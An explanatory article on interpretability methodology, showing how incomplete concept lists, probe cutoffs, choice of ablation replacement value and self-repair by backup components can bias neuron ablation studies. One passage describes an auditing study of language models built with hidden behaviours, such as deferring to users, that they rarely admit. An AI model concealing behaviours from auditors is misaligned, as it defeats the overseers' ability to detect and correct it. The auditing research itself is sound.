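# Incomplete concept inventories and bias in neuron ablation studies

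## What does a neuron ablation study claim, and where does the list of concepts come in?

In a neuron ablation study, researchers switch off small parts of a trained neural network and measure what the network can no longer do. Neuroscientists would like to do the same to brains, but silencing a single chosen cell is technically hard (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*). In an artificial network, anyone who has the weights can silence any neuron and record how all the others respond.

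Before they switch anything off, researchers in many of these studies also try to work out what each part of the network responds to by checking it against a list of concepts fixed in advance. No practical list covers everything a network may have learned to tell apart. If a part tracks something that isn't on the list, the check gives the same result as for a part that tracks nothing.

Suppose a network sorts photographs into types of scene, such as "street", "kitchen" and "stairwell". It consists of thousands of *units*. A unit here is one neuron or, in a convolutional network (which processes images with small sliding filters), one channel, the output of one filter. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word more widely, for any part of a network that yields a single number and can have a meaning of its own. The number a unit yields is its *activation*,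 which researchers can both read and overwrite. One unit in this network has a high activation when a photograph contains a staircase and a low one otherwise, but nobody knows this at the start of the study.

A *concept* is a property of inputs that a unit's activation may track, such as "tree" or "past tense". The researchers choose "tree", "car" and "dog" as their *concept inventory*. They then assemble a *probe dataset* of 1,000 photographs and label each one for these three concepts, but not for staircases. They run a *probe*, a score or small classifier that measures how well a unit's activations predict each concept in the inventory, and find that the staircase unit's activations predict none of them.

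Such units exist. Bau, Zhou and colleagues labelled individual units in *Network Dissection*, an early and influential project. They list unit 53 in the fifth convolutional layer of one scene classifier as a stairway unit.

### The four steps of the usual study

Studies differ a good deal in detail, but most that combine labelling with removal go through the same sequence:

1. Choose a concept inventory and a probe dataset that carries its labels.
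2. Match units to the inventory. A unit that scores above some threshold takes the name of its best concept, and a unit that scores below it for every concept stays an *unlabelled unit*.
3. Ablate units, both matched and unmatched. *Ablation* means replacing a unit's activation with a fixed or unrelated value (zero, in the simplest case) and running the network again. The *outcome measure* is whatever the researchers score afterwards, such as accuracy over all classes or accuracy on one class.
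4. Draw a conclusion about what the units do.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, is a good example of a neuron ablation study. They studied a network that sorted photographs into 365 types of scene and had been trained without object labels. Some of its units still responded to trees, and they wanted to know whether this was a spurious correlation or whether such units had a causal role. They compared the 512 units of the last convolutional layer with an inventory of 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours, and found units that matched 93 of these concepts. To ablate a unit, they set its output to zero, without changing or retraining the rest of the network.

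The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" were labeled snow, mountains, houses and trees. When these units were removed, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top twenty units lowered this accuracy to 53.5% but lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the size of an ablation's effect depends on which outcome is measured.

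The study concludes from results like these that the object detectors are not spurious. This conclusion depends little on whether the inventory is complete. If a unit responds to snow and removing the unit damages the recognition of ski resorts, that finding holds whatever else the list lacks, though the unit could have other functions as well. Completeness matters much more for another of the study's conclusions, that the most interpretable units are the ones that matter to many classes, while units that matter to one class or none are less interpretable. "Less interpretable" here means a poorer match with the best of 1,825 concepts, and a unit can match poorly because it responds to a concept missing from the list.

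Researchers still use this design on language models. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes program code. Wilam built the inventory by applying a rule to the whole Python language, which included every element of the grammar that appears as its own text and every public built-in name, for a total of 206 constructs. Wilam wrote test prompts for 188 of them and, for each construct, selected the 5% of the model's 147,456 neurons that responded to it most strongly. Sixteen constructs had positions where the grammar dictates what comes next. For 14 of these 16, at the end of the model's main training run, zeroing the construct's neurons raised the prediction error at those positions more than zeroing an equally large random set did.

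The list is about as systematic as one could ask for, but it is incomplete. It omits eleven pieces of newer Python syntax, including the "except\*" clause for handling groups of errors, because the reference collection of Python files held too few examples. The model was trained on code in 607 programming languages, but the list covers only Python. Wilam acknowledges that a neuron that belongs to no construct's set "may carry something the battery does not contain", where the battery is the collection of test prompts.

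### Three statements about an unlabelled unit

Back to the staircase unit, which has come through the matching step without a label. It is easy to slide between three statements about it:

- The unit matches nothing on the list.
- The unit encodes nothing.
- The network does not use the unit.

The matching step shows only that the unit matches no concept on the list. For example, suppose the unit is active on 60 of the 1,000 photographs, and someone later marks the staircases too.

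| Concept | Unit active when the concept is present | Unit active when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| tree | 18 of 300 (6%) | 42 of 700 (6%) |
| car | 12 of 200 (6%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| dog | 3 of 50 (6%) | 57 of 950 (6%) |
| staircase (not in the inventory) | 57 of 60 (95%) | 3 of 940 (0.3%) |

Knowing whether a photograph shows a tree, a car or a dog doesn't help predict whether the unit is active, so by the study's own measure the unit is completely blank. The last row, which the study never computes, shows that the unit is an excellent staircase detector. Information is *encoded* in a unit if one can read it from the unit's activations, so this unit encodes whether a photograph shows a staircase.

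Researchers have known about this gap for years but have mostly addressed it in passing. *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs (2019)* found matches for more than 90% of the units in every layer it examined. It suggests that some of the remaining units may respond to things such as punctuation, which its list of word parts, words and phrases could not capture, and that others may be dead units that respond to no concept. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons (2020)* offers similar possible reasons for the behaviour its labels could not explain, including noise and concepts missing from the labelled dataset. These explanations are conjectures, and neither passage establishes which one holds for which unit. An ablation study would require that information.

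*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that probing can find only concepts that researchers were already looking for and had defined well enough to label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, counts it as a misuse of probes to conclude from low accuracy that a network does not encode a property. A weak probe can miss a property even when it is on the list. The survey's definition of a concept also allows for properties with no natural description in human terms. If networks rely on many of these, adding more words to the inventory will not make it complete.

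Whether the network *uses* the unit is a separate question. Information is used if the network's output depends on it. Suppose two versions of the scene classifier are identical up to and including the staircase unit. In one, the later layers give the unit a large weight in deciding on "stairwell". In the other, every connection leading out of the unit has weight zero. The unit's activations are the same in both, so matching can't distinguish them and gives the same table and the same verdict, "no match". Setting the unit to zero does distinguish them. The first version drops from recognising 36 of the 40 stairwells in the dataset to recognising 6, while the second version's output doesn't change.

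The second version is plausible because networks do hold information they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another and found that the models encoded linguistic properties the task did not require. In controlled tests with synthetic data, models encoded such properties well above chance even when the properties were distributed in the data as random noise.

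Ablating a unit can also affect a network's output even when the unit encodes nothing about the input. If a unit's activation is 5 on every input, for example, later layers may have adjusted to that constant, and setting it to zero can disrupt their computations.

Researchers therefore run ablations to test use without relying on the labels. *Causal Abstraction (2023)*, a theoretical treatment of such experiments, notes that ablation addresses whether a model uses a concept, but not how. A null result is even weaker evidence because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a copy of the removed information elsewhere in the network can preserve the behaviour. If the invented classifier had a second staircase unit, removing the first might change nothing.

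### Who pays for the confusion

Wrongly judging a neuron irrelevant most directly harms engineers who prune networks, because they delete such neurons. Formica, Bombarda and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Resource-constrained Software Systems with DNN Components*, shrank VGG-19, an image classifier that distinguishes 1,000 categories, for settings that need only ten broad classes such as "dog", "ship" and "truck". They derived rules that predict each class from the activations in two large layers, kept the neurons that appeared in a rule and deleted the others. The first pass removed 1,474 of 4,096 neurons in one layer and 1,739 of 4,096 in the other. Accuracy on the ten classes fell from 84.79% to 81.71%.

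That is a small drop for so many deleted neurons, and it may be acceptable on a device that will only ever see those ten classes. But a drop of three points means that the deleted neurons, taken together, contributed something even to the concepts on the list. The test could not measure what they contributed to anything else. Formica and colleagues acknowledge that the removed neurons "may still contribute to classes outside the target concepts". Anyone who later wants the pruned network to recognise an eleventh class has no figure for how much the deletions would affect it.

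People who try to remove an unwanted concept from a model, for instance to stop an image generator from producing explicit pictures, face a related problem. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods tend to degrade the images a model makes of other, harmless things. Engineers can check for this damage only on concepts that somebody thought to list. The list of concepts to remove can also be incomplete. The paper gives the example "child drinking beer", which is missing from an inventory that lists "child" and "beer" only as separate, innocent entries. Mansi, Kori and colleagues also found that the neurons most closely tied to a concept shift from step to step during retraining, so a match that was correct at the start can soon be out of date.

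Missing concepts matter especially to auditors, who are looking for something that a model's developers did not intend and perhaps did not imagine. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would rarely admit to, and set an automated investigator to find them. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 30.9% with a tool that worked through 106 ready-made test instructions. The tool's effect varied widely between behaviours. It raised detection of a habit of deferring to users from 17 runs in 64 to 41, but lowered detection of a hidden concern for animal welfare from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the tool's limits to its instructions, which cover a "fairly narrow set of scenarios", most of them about high-stakes sabotage.

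The parallel is loose, because a list of test scenarios differs from an inventory of concepts for units, but the same reasoning applies. If an auditor checks every unit against a list of concepts, finds no match for anything alarming and declares the model clean, that result mostly reflects which concepts the list includes.

Few researchers would dispute that concept inventories have gaps. It is much less clear how large an error a missing concept can introduce into an ablation study's result, or how anyone can detect that error when nobody has labelled the concept that causes it.

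## How does a probe decide that a unit matches no concept?

Whether a unit goes unlabelled depends on how researchers score it against the inventory and where they set the cutoff. The best-known procedure for image networks comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau et al., 2017), which treated every unit as a crude tool for outlining one kind of thing in a photograph and measured how well its outlines matched those in a labelled dataset.

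### From activations to a label

The inventory had 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures up to objects and whole scenes. The probe dataset, Broden, merged several existing collections of labelled images. Most of its labels apply to single pixels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. A concept needed at least ten example images to be included.

A convolutional unit yields a grid of activations for each photograph, one for each region of the image. The procedure then runs as follows:

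1. Record the unit's activations at every position in every image.
2. Find the level that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed. Each unit gets its own level.
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and mark every pixel above that level as active.
4. For each concept, compute the *intersection over union* (IoU). This is the number of pixels that are both active and labelled with the concept, divided by the number that are at least one of the two.
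5. Take the concept with the highest IoU. If the score exceeds 0.04, the unit gets that concept's name. Otherwise it stays unlabelled.

The pixel counts are totals over the dataset, so a unit can't earn a label from a few striking images.

Suppose a unit has 1,000 active pixels in total and lamps cover 2,000 pixels. If the two regions share 150 pixels, their union is 1,000 + 2,000 − 150 = 2,850, and the IoU is 150/2,850, or 0.053. The probe labels the unit a lamp detector. If they share only 100 pixels, the IoU is 100/2,900, or 0.034, and the unit gets no label. The unit needs at least 116 shared pixels to get the lamp label.

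Both verdicts are easy to over-interpret. The "lamp detector" has 850 of its 1,000 active pixels on things that aren't lamps. The unlabelled unit has 100 active pixels on lamps, ten times as many as expected by chance. Its 1,000 active pixels are the top 0.5% of the dataset's 200,000 pixels, and lamps cover 1% of the dataset, so a unit with no relation to lamps would have about 10 active pixels on them, for an IoU of 0.003.

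A unit is unlikely to get a label by chance, since even a concept that covered every pixel in the dataset would score only 0.005 against such a small active region. A label is therefore fair evidence that the unit tracks something connected with the concept, but a missing label is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

Many units score close to the cutoff for matching a concept. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) applied the procedure to several image networks and found that the average unit's best IoU was between 0.03 and 0.05. Even the units showcased on Bau and colleagues' project page range from 0.058 to 0.293.

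Bau and colleagues report that their comparisons between networks are insensitive to the cutoff. A different cutoff changes how many units get labels in every network but leaves the order of the networks the same. This doesn't help someone running an ablation study, who needs to sort individual units into labelled and unlabelled groups, because changing the cutoff moves units from one group to the other.

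Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels. In the last convolutional layer of one scene classifier, raters could agree on a description for 194 of 256 units, and the procedure's label fitted 71% of those. In the first layer, it fitted only 37% of the 57 units that people could describe. They attributed this to the inventory, which had only enough colours and textures to match a minority of the early units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same project, breaks the ratings down by type of concept. In the last layer, the labels fitted 75% of object units but only 39% of texture units. Raters accepted 96% of the descriptions that other people had written for the texture units.

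IoU is a reasonable score. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by altering the labels of concepts that units were known to match well. One test deleted half of a concept's labels, and another doubled the number by adding labels to random inputs. A useful score should fall in both tests. IoU fell for 94% of units in the first and for almost all of them in the second. Plain accuracy fell for only 24% and 70%, because most inputs neither activate the unit nor contain the concept, and these easy cases dominate the score.

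Oikarinen and colleagues also give a small example of another effect of an incomplete list. A unit is active on dogs and cats but on no other animals. Its IoU is 1 for "pet" and 0.67 for "dog". If the inventory lacks "pet", the probe labels the unit "dog", with a high score, rather than leaving it unlabelled.

### Ranking units in a language model

With language models, researchers often work in the opposite direction. They choose a concept, such as past tense, and rank all the units in a layer by how relevant they are to it. A ranking has no natural counterpart to the 0.04 cutoff, because some unit always comes first, even if none encodes the concept. A unit is then unlabelled if it ranks outside, say, the top 50 for every concept on the list.

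Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared three ways to produce such a ranking:

- Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from all the units together, then rank the units by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign.
- Train a Gaussian classifier, which assumes that activations follow a bell curve for each value of the concept. Then pick units one at a time, always adding the one that improves the predictions most.
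- Skip the classifier and compare averages. If a unit's mean activation is 0.9 on past-tense verbs and 0.2 on present-tense verbs, it scores 0.7. For a concept with more than two values, add up the differences between all pairs.

They tried these on a multilingual version of BERT, a language model with 768 units in each layer. The main experiment covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute (such as gender, number or tense) and layer.

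Earlier studies usually evaluated a ranking by how accurately the classifier that produced it could predict from the top-ranked units. Antverg and Belinkov tested every ranking with both classifiers and added reversed and random rankings for comparison. If accuracy measures the quality of a ranking, a best-first ranking should beat a random one, and a random one should beat a worst-first one, with either classifier. This held in almost half of the 156 combinations. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of units. Sometimes the Gaussian classifier did better with units in random or even worst-first order than the linear classifier did with its own top-ranked units, and sometimes the linear classifier outperformed the Gaussian one in the same way.

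High accuracy can thus come from a strong classifier. The Gaussian classifier seems to have partly memorised which word goes with which label, because its advantage on real labels over randomly assigned ones was smaller than the linear classifier's. The opposite error, missing information that a unit does hold, matters more for unlabelled units. When few informative units followed a bell curve, the Gaussian classifier sometimes did worse than always guessing the most common answer. A unit could hold plenty of information about tense and still rank low because its activations didn't follow a bell curve.

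Antverg and Belinkov also found that the information a model encodes is not the same as the information it uses. They changed the activations of the top-ranked units and checked which words the model then predicted. To change a word's gender, for example, they shifted each unit's activation towards its average for the other gender. The change succeeded if the model predicted the same word with only its gender changed.

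For Spanish gender in an early layer, shifting the 50 units with the largest differences in means made 49% of the predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same 50 units to zero made only 1% wrong. The ranking by means had usually done worse than the linear and Gaussian rankings when a classifier was used to compare them, but here it usually did better, and with fewer units. For Spanish number in the last layer, its success rate was 40% with 80 units, against 23% with 150 for the linear ranking and 16% with 140 for the Gaussian one. The units that make a concept easiest to read are evidently not always the ones the model uses.

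A more recent method scores neurons from the start by their effect on the model's output. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) looked for "concept neurons" in GPT-2 large, a language model with 774 million parameters. For the concept of hate speech, they averaged the model's internal representations of 2,000 hateful comments into a single vector and fed it back into the model as an input. They also drew up a list of hate-related target words. They then zeroed each neuron's contribution in turn and added up the absolute changes in the target words' log-probabilities. The neurons with the largest totals became the concept neurons. Because one vector represents all the examples, the amount of work doesn't grow with their number.

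For gender, Kavuri and colleagues subtracted each neuron's effect on words of the other gender. Switching off the top 11 "male" neurons cut the model's accuracy at identifying men from their biographies from 98% to 5% and raised its accuracy for women from 95% to 99%. The model was answering "female" for nearly everyone. This shows that the neurons influence the choice between masculine and feminine words, but not that the model stores information about gender in them.

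The hate speech result is harder to interpret because that score has no such subtraction. With the top ten neurons turned off, the probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences fell to about five in a million. Kavuri and colleagues report no matching test on harmless sentences, so the model may need these neurons to predict almost anything.

Like any other inventory, the list of target words can be incomplete, and a neuron that affects hateful language through words missing from it will score low. A neuron can also score low if its effect depends on later layers, because the method skips those layers and passes the output of each neuron's layer straight to the final prediction step.

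### Five reasons for finding nothing

A unit can fail every test for at least five reasons. The table gives an example of each, again using the invented unit with 1,000 active pixels.

| Reason | Example | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Its concept is not on the list | The unit tracks staircases and shares 10 of 2,000 lamp pixels by chance | 0.003 |
| Its concept is rare in the probe dataset | The unit covers every pixel of a listed concept, but there are only 30 | 0.030 |
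| The code is spread over several units | The unit covers 100 of 2,000 lamp pixels, and other units cover the rest | 0.034 |
| The signal lies outside the thresholded range | Medium activations mark lamps, but the top 0.5% share only 10 of 2,000 lamp pixels | 0.003 |
| The unit encodes nothing | The unit shares 10 of 2,000 lamp pixels by chance | 0.003 |

The probe classifies all five units as matching no concept, and three of them have the same score. The score alone can't show which of the five reasons applies to a unit. Even the near misses at 0.030 and 0.034 are ambiguous, because a staircase unit could score about as high if the concept list included "banister". Further checks with the same data can reveal some of the reasons.

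A concept that is too rare to match is the easiest problem to detect, because the check takes only arithmetic. IoU cannot exceed the size of the smaller region divided by the size of the larger one. If the active region is 0.5% of all pixels, a concept that covers less than 0.02% or more than 12.5% of them cannot reach an IoU of 0.04, even if the unit detects every instance. Researchers can calculate this ceiling for every concept before they examine any units, though the exact limits shift a little in practice because Bau and colleagues count only images with labels of the relevant type. The limits arise because the active region is fixed at 0.5%, which suits some concepts and not others. Oikarinen and colleagues also found it hard to choose one activation cutoff that works for all units. In their tests, scores that used the full range of activations, such as correlation, tended to do better.

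A probe can look for signals outside the top 0.5% by repeating the comparison at other activation levels. La Rosa and colleagues sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five bands, from weakest to strongest. Masking any one band changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of a scene classifier's predictions, and masking the top 0.5% changed 12.9%. The network therefore uses activations that the standard procedure discards. These results don't show that a weak activation matters as much as a strong one, because the bands hold different numbers of activations. The standard procedure would also miss a unit that stops activating when its concept appears, because the unit's strongest activations occur where the concept is absent.

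The 0.04 cutoff doesn't work for these wider bands, though. La Rosa and colleagues allowed labels to combine up to three concepts, and 93% of the labels in the weakest band were generic ones such as "black OR blue OR grey", even though the average IoU there was 0.27, almost seven times the cutoff. Large regions overlap with common colours whatever the unit is doing. Untrained networks received the same sort of labels in every band, so they are a useful baseline for recognising meaningless matches.

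Spread-out codes are probably the most serious problem these checks can detect. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier and applied a random rotation, which turned each unit into a blend of all the originals. A rotation is reversible, so it destroys no information, but the number of different concepts that matched a single unit fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the later layers on the rotated activations and found that the classifier worked almost as well, with an accuracy of 51.7%, against 51.9% when they retrained without the rotation.

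Trained networks can divide a function among several units even when nobody has deliberately rotated them. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) studied an older type of language model with 1,300 units and searched for small groups that control whether a verb is singular or plural. Changing five units at the subject of the sentence flipped the verb in 89% of cases. When they applied the change at every word, they recovered two units that an earlier study had found by ablating units one at a time, along with others it had missed. Two of the missed units appeared in all 25 runs.

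If a probe trained on the whole layer predicts lamps well and no single unit does, the code for lamps is spread across units. But a linear probe can miss a code that combines units nonlinearly, and a very flexible probe may learn to recognise lamps itself from whatever the layer contains. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) compared linear probes, small neural networks and decision trees on the network inside Stockfish, a leading chess program. They conclude that a linear probe's accuracy is a somewhat unreliable guide to how important a concept is.

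The remaining unmatched units either encode a concept missing from the list or encode nothing. If a unit's activation is the same on every input, it encodes nothing about those inputs. Otherwise, the existing labels can't distinguish the two cases. Bau and colleagues warned when they introduced the procedure that a unit which matches a concept absent from Broden "will not score well for interpretability".

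## What does removing a unit measure?

Experimenters can use ablation to test the units that matching leaves unexplained. The later layers of a network take a number from every unit as input, so removing a unit means replacing its activation with another number. Every ablation therefore compares the network running on the unit's real activation with the network running on a replacement, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

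### What to put in the unit's place

Researchers mostly choose among four kinds of replacement:

- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero on every input.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to the unit's average over a dataset.
- *Resample ablation* uses the unit's activation on another input, usually a random one. In *counterfactual ablation*, a variant, the other input is a near copy that lacks the property of interest, such as the same photograph with the staircase edited out.
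- *Optimal ablation* sets the activation to whichever constant harms the network's performance least.

Zero ablation can damage a network even when the removed unit encodes nothing, as with the earlier unit whose activation is 5 on every input. Suppose a later unit scores each photograph for "kitchen" by adding up evidence from elsewhere, adding twice this constant and subtracting 10. The last two steps normally cancel, because 2 × 5 − 10 = 0. Zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0, so every kitchen score drops by 10 and the network may stop recognising kitchens. Mean ablation replaces 5 with 5, so it changes nothing.

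The table compares this unit with the staircase unit, assuming that the staircase unit's activation is 10 on the 60 photographs where it is active and 0 on the other 940.

| Replacement | Constant unit | Staircase unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, which disturbs later layers | 0, as if no photograph had a staircase |
| Mean | 5, no change | 0.6, a value that never occurs naturally |
| Random other input | 5, no change | 0 in 94% of cases, 10 in 6% |
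| Least harmful constant | 5, no change | Depends on the later layers |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting an activation into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Only the variation can carry information about the input, so damage from zero ablation alone is not evidence that the network was using that information.

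Real language models contain something close to the constant unit. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a handful of activations in LLaMA2-7B that were thousands of times larger than is typical. These activations occur at fixed places, such as the first word of a text, and barely vary from one text to another. The largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When the researchers set four of these activations to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set the same four to their means instead, accuracy was 68.94%. Zeroing four ordinary activations caused no drop.

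Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On one text dataset, zeroing the massive activations raised Mistral-7B's perplexity from 4.99 to about 26 million, but raised Falcon-2-11B's only from 4.91 to 5.28. Mean ablation left both models' perplexity unchanged. Owen and colleagues found no clear sign that predicted which models zeroing would harm.

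Zero can also be a strange choice for a unit that does encode something. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a network's components. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 when a statement is true and 5 when it is false. Setting it to 0 moves it beyond the "false" end of its range instead of erasing the difference between true and false.

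Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured this on a scale. They paired true and false statements that differed in one detail, then assigned a dose of +1 to a neuron's activation on the statement being tested, −1 to its activation on the opposite statement, and 0 to the midpoint. In the example, the midpoint is 7, so replacing a true statement's 9 with 0 gives a dose of −3.5, well past a full switch to "false". Replacing a false statement's 5 with 0 gives +3.5, which exaggerates the existing signal. The mean is a better replacement on average, but it can differ from the midpoint of a particular pair, and when the pair's two activations are close together, even a small difference produces a large dose. In zero, mean and resample ablation, the dose depends on the data and isn't set by the experimenter.

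Optimal ablation is meant to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of inserting a bad value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the first effect *deletion* and the second *spoofing*. A replacement value can spoof the model by making it treat one input as another, or by conflicting with the other activations and putting the model in a state that never arose in training.

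Let L(a) be the average loss when a component is fixed at the value a, where loss means disagreement with the intact model's predictions. Optimal ablation uses the value a\* that makes L(a) smallest. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can give a lower loss than a\*. Resample ablation picks its value without regard to the current input, so its expected loss is an average of L over many values, which can't be lower than L(a\*). All four methods remove all of the component's information about the input, so Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond L(a\*) must come from spoofing. This argument doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement value still depends on the input and may preserve some useful information.

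They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The components they removed were *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and *MLP blocks*, which contain a layer's neurons. Both are much larger than single neurons. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resample ablation and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. So for a typical component, almost nine-tenths of the apparent damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value.

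To find the least harmful constant, the procedure in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean and adjusts it step by step to lower the loss. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives an approximate formula for a single unit's best constant and shows that, under fairly restrictive conditions, the best constant is the mean.

How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the claim. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested small sets of components that seemed to produce a model's prediction. Removing such a set gave results within seven percentage points of one another under zero, mean and resample ablation. Keeping only that set and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared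 the neurons that mattered most to different domains of tasks. Removing a domain's own neurons lowered its accuracy more than removing another domain's did, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a counterfactual value. Comparisons between groups of units may therefore depend less on the replacement value than the size of any one effect does.

An unnatural replacement can also produce a plausible result through a route the network doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. This is sometimes harmless, but it can also trigger dormant behaviour. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that distance from the natural activations isn't enough to distinguish harmless replacements from misleading ones, because both can lie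 far away.

### Why a small effect doesn't show that a unit is unused

Removing a unit may do little damage because the network has a duplicate, such as the second staircase unit imagined earlier. If the later layers use the higher of the two activations, the classifier recognises 36 of 40 stairwells when both units work, still 36 when either one is set to zero, and 6 when both are set to zero. The measured effect of removing either unit alone is therefore 0, even though removing both loses 30 stairwells.

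*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from GPT-2 small, on the same task of naming the recipient. Three attention heads help write the correct name. The model's score for that name normally exceeds its score for the wrong one by 2.57, and removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Earlier researchers identified eight backup heads that make up for the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

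Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same local influence on the output and the same single-ablation effect of zero. No score based only on these measurements can distinguish them, so studying the intact network more closely won't always reveal a backup.

Later layers can compensate for a removed unit even when the network has no exact duplicate of it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the answer, and some late MLP layers, which normally push down the model's leading answer, pushed it down less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes made up for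 about 70% of the loss. The model's weights stayed the same, so the later layers compensated because their inputs changed, not through learning.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next word with the drop in that score after the head was ablated. If the head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. This compensation varied widely from word to word, and sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the prediction improved without the head.

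Perhaps 30% of this repair came from a step that rescales the network's internal state before the final prediction. Removing a head usually makes that state smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Zero ablation can shrink the state enough to raise the correct word's score, even when the head was helping to predict that word.

Ahmad and colleagues disagree with Rushing and Nanda, who thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they varied the strength of the signal from one or two key neurons and measured how much each of 81 later components helped or hindered the correct verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal's strength. Of these, 52 were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, which worked increasingly in favour of the correct verdict as the signal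 weakened. On this account, the counterweights' opposition is already present before an ablation, and weakening the signal releases it rather than switching on anything new.

This evidence comes from a single task, and the straight line holds only within the natural range of activations. But if the account is right, the amount of compensation in an ablation study depends partly on the replacement value. Whether the backups are dormant or already active, a small effect from removing one component is weak evidence that the network doesn't normally use it. Most of the other evidence for compensation comes from attention heads and whole layers, so it is unclear how often compensation hides the effect of removing a single neuron.

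Networks can also relearn a concept if they are retrained after the ablation. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to pick out names in text. They ranked its neurons by how strongly they responded to place names and set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its answers that are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, it recovered to 0.915. The concept had moved towards earlier layers and into neurons that had previously responded to similar things.

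Good performance after pruning and retraining doesn't show that the deleted neurons were unused or that the concept survived the pruning. The original training had taken only three passes through the data, so the model may have relearned much of the concept from the labelled examples.

### Removing one unit or many

Removing units in groups can reveal what single ablations miss. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that removing two units together from a small network for reading handwritten digits did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. But nobody can test every group. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million sets of three.

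Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting with components already known to matter. They measure each candidate's effect with the known components in place and again with them removed, then rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact network. The 94% fell to about 40% when they started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method was detecting backups for the original three heads, not just the general effects of damaging the network.

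To use this method, a researcher must know which units to remove together. A study that groups units by label would not remove the two staircase units together, because neither has a label. Removing very large groups can mislead in the opposite way, because almost any network will fail if it loses enough units. A fair test also removes random groups of the same size for comparison, as Wilam did with the neurons for Python constructs.

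### The outcome measure is a second inventory

Even with a good replacement and the right group of units, an ablation study can detect the loss of an ability only if it measures that ability. The outcome measure is therefore a second inventory, and it can be incomplete just as a list of concepts can. For example, if zeroing the single staircase unit in the original classifier affects only stairwells, the study will detect the effect only if it measures performance on stairwells.

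| What the study scores | Result of removing the unit |
|---|---|
| Stairwells (40 photographs) | Accuracy falls from 90% to 15% |
| All 1,000 photographs | Accuracy falls by 3 percentage points |
| Kitchens and streets | No change |
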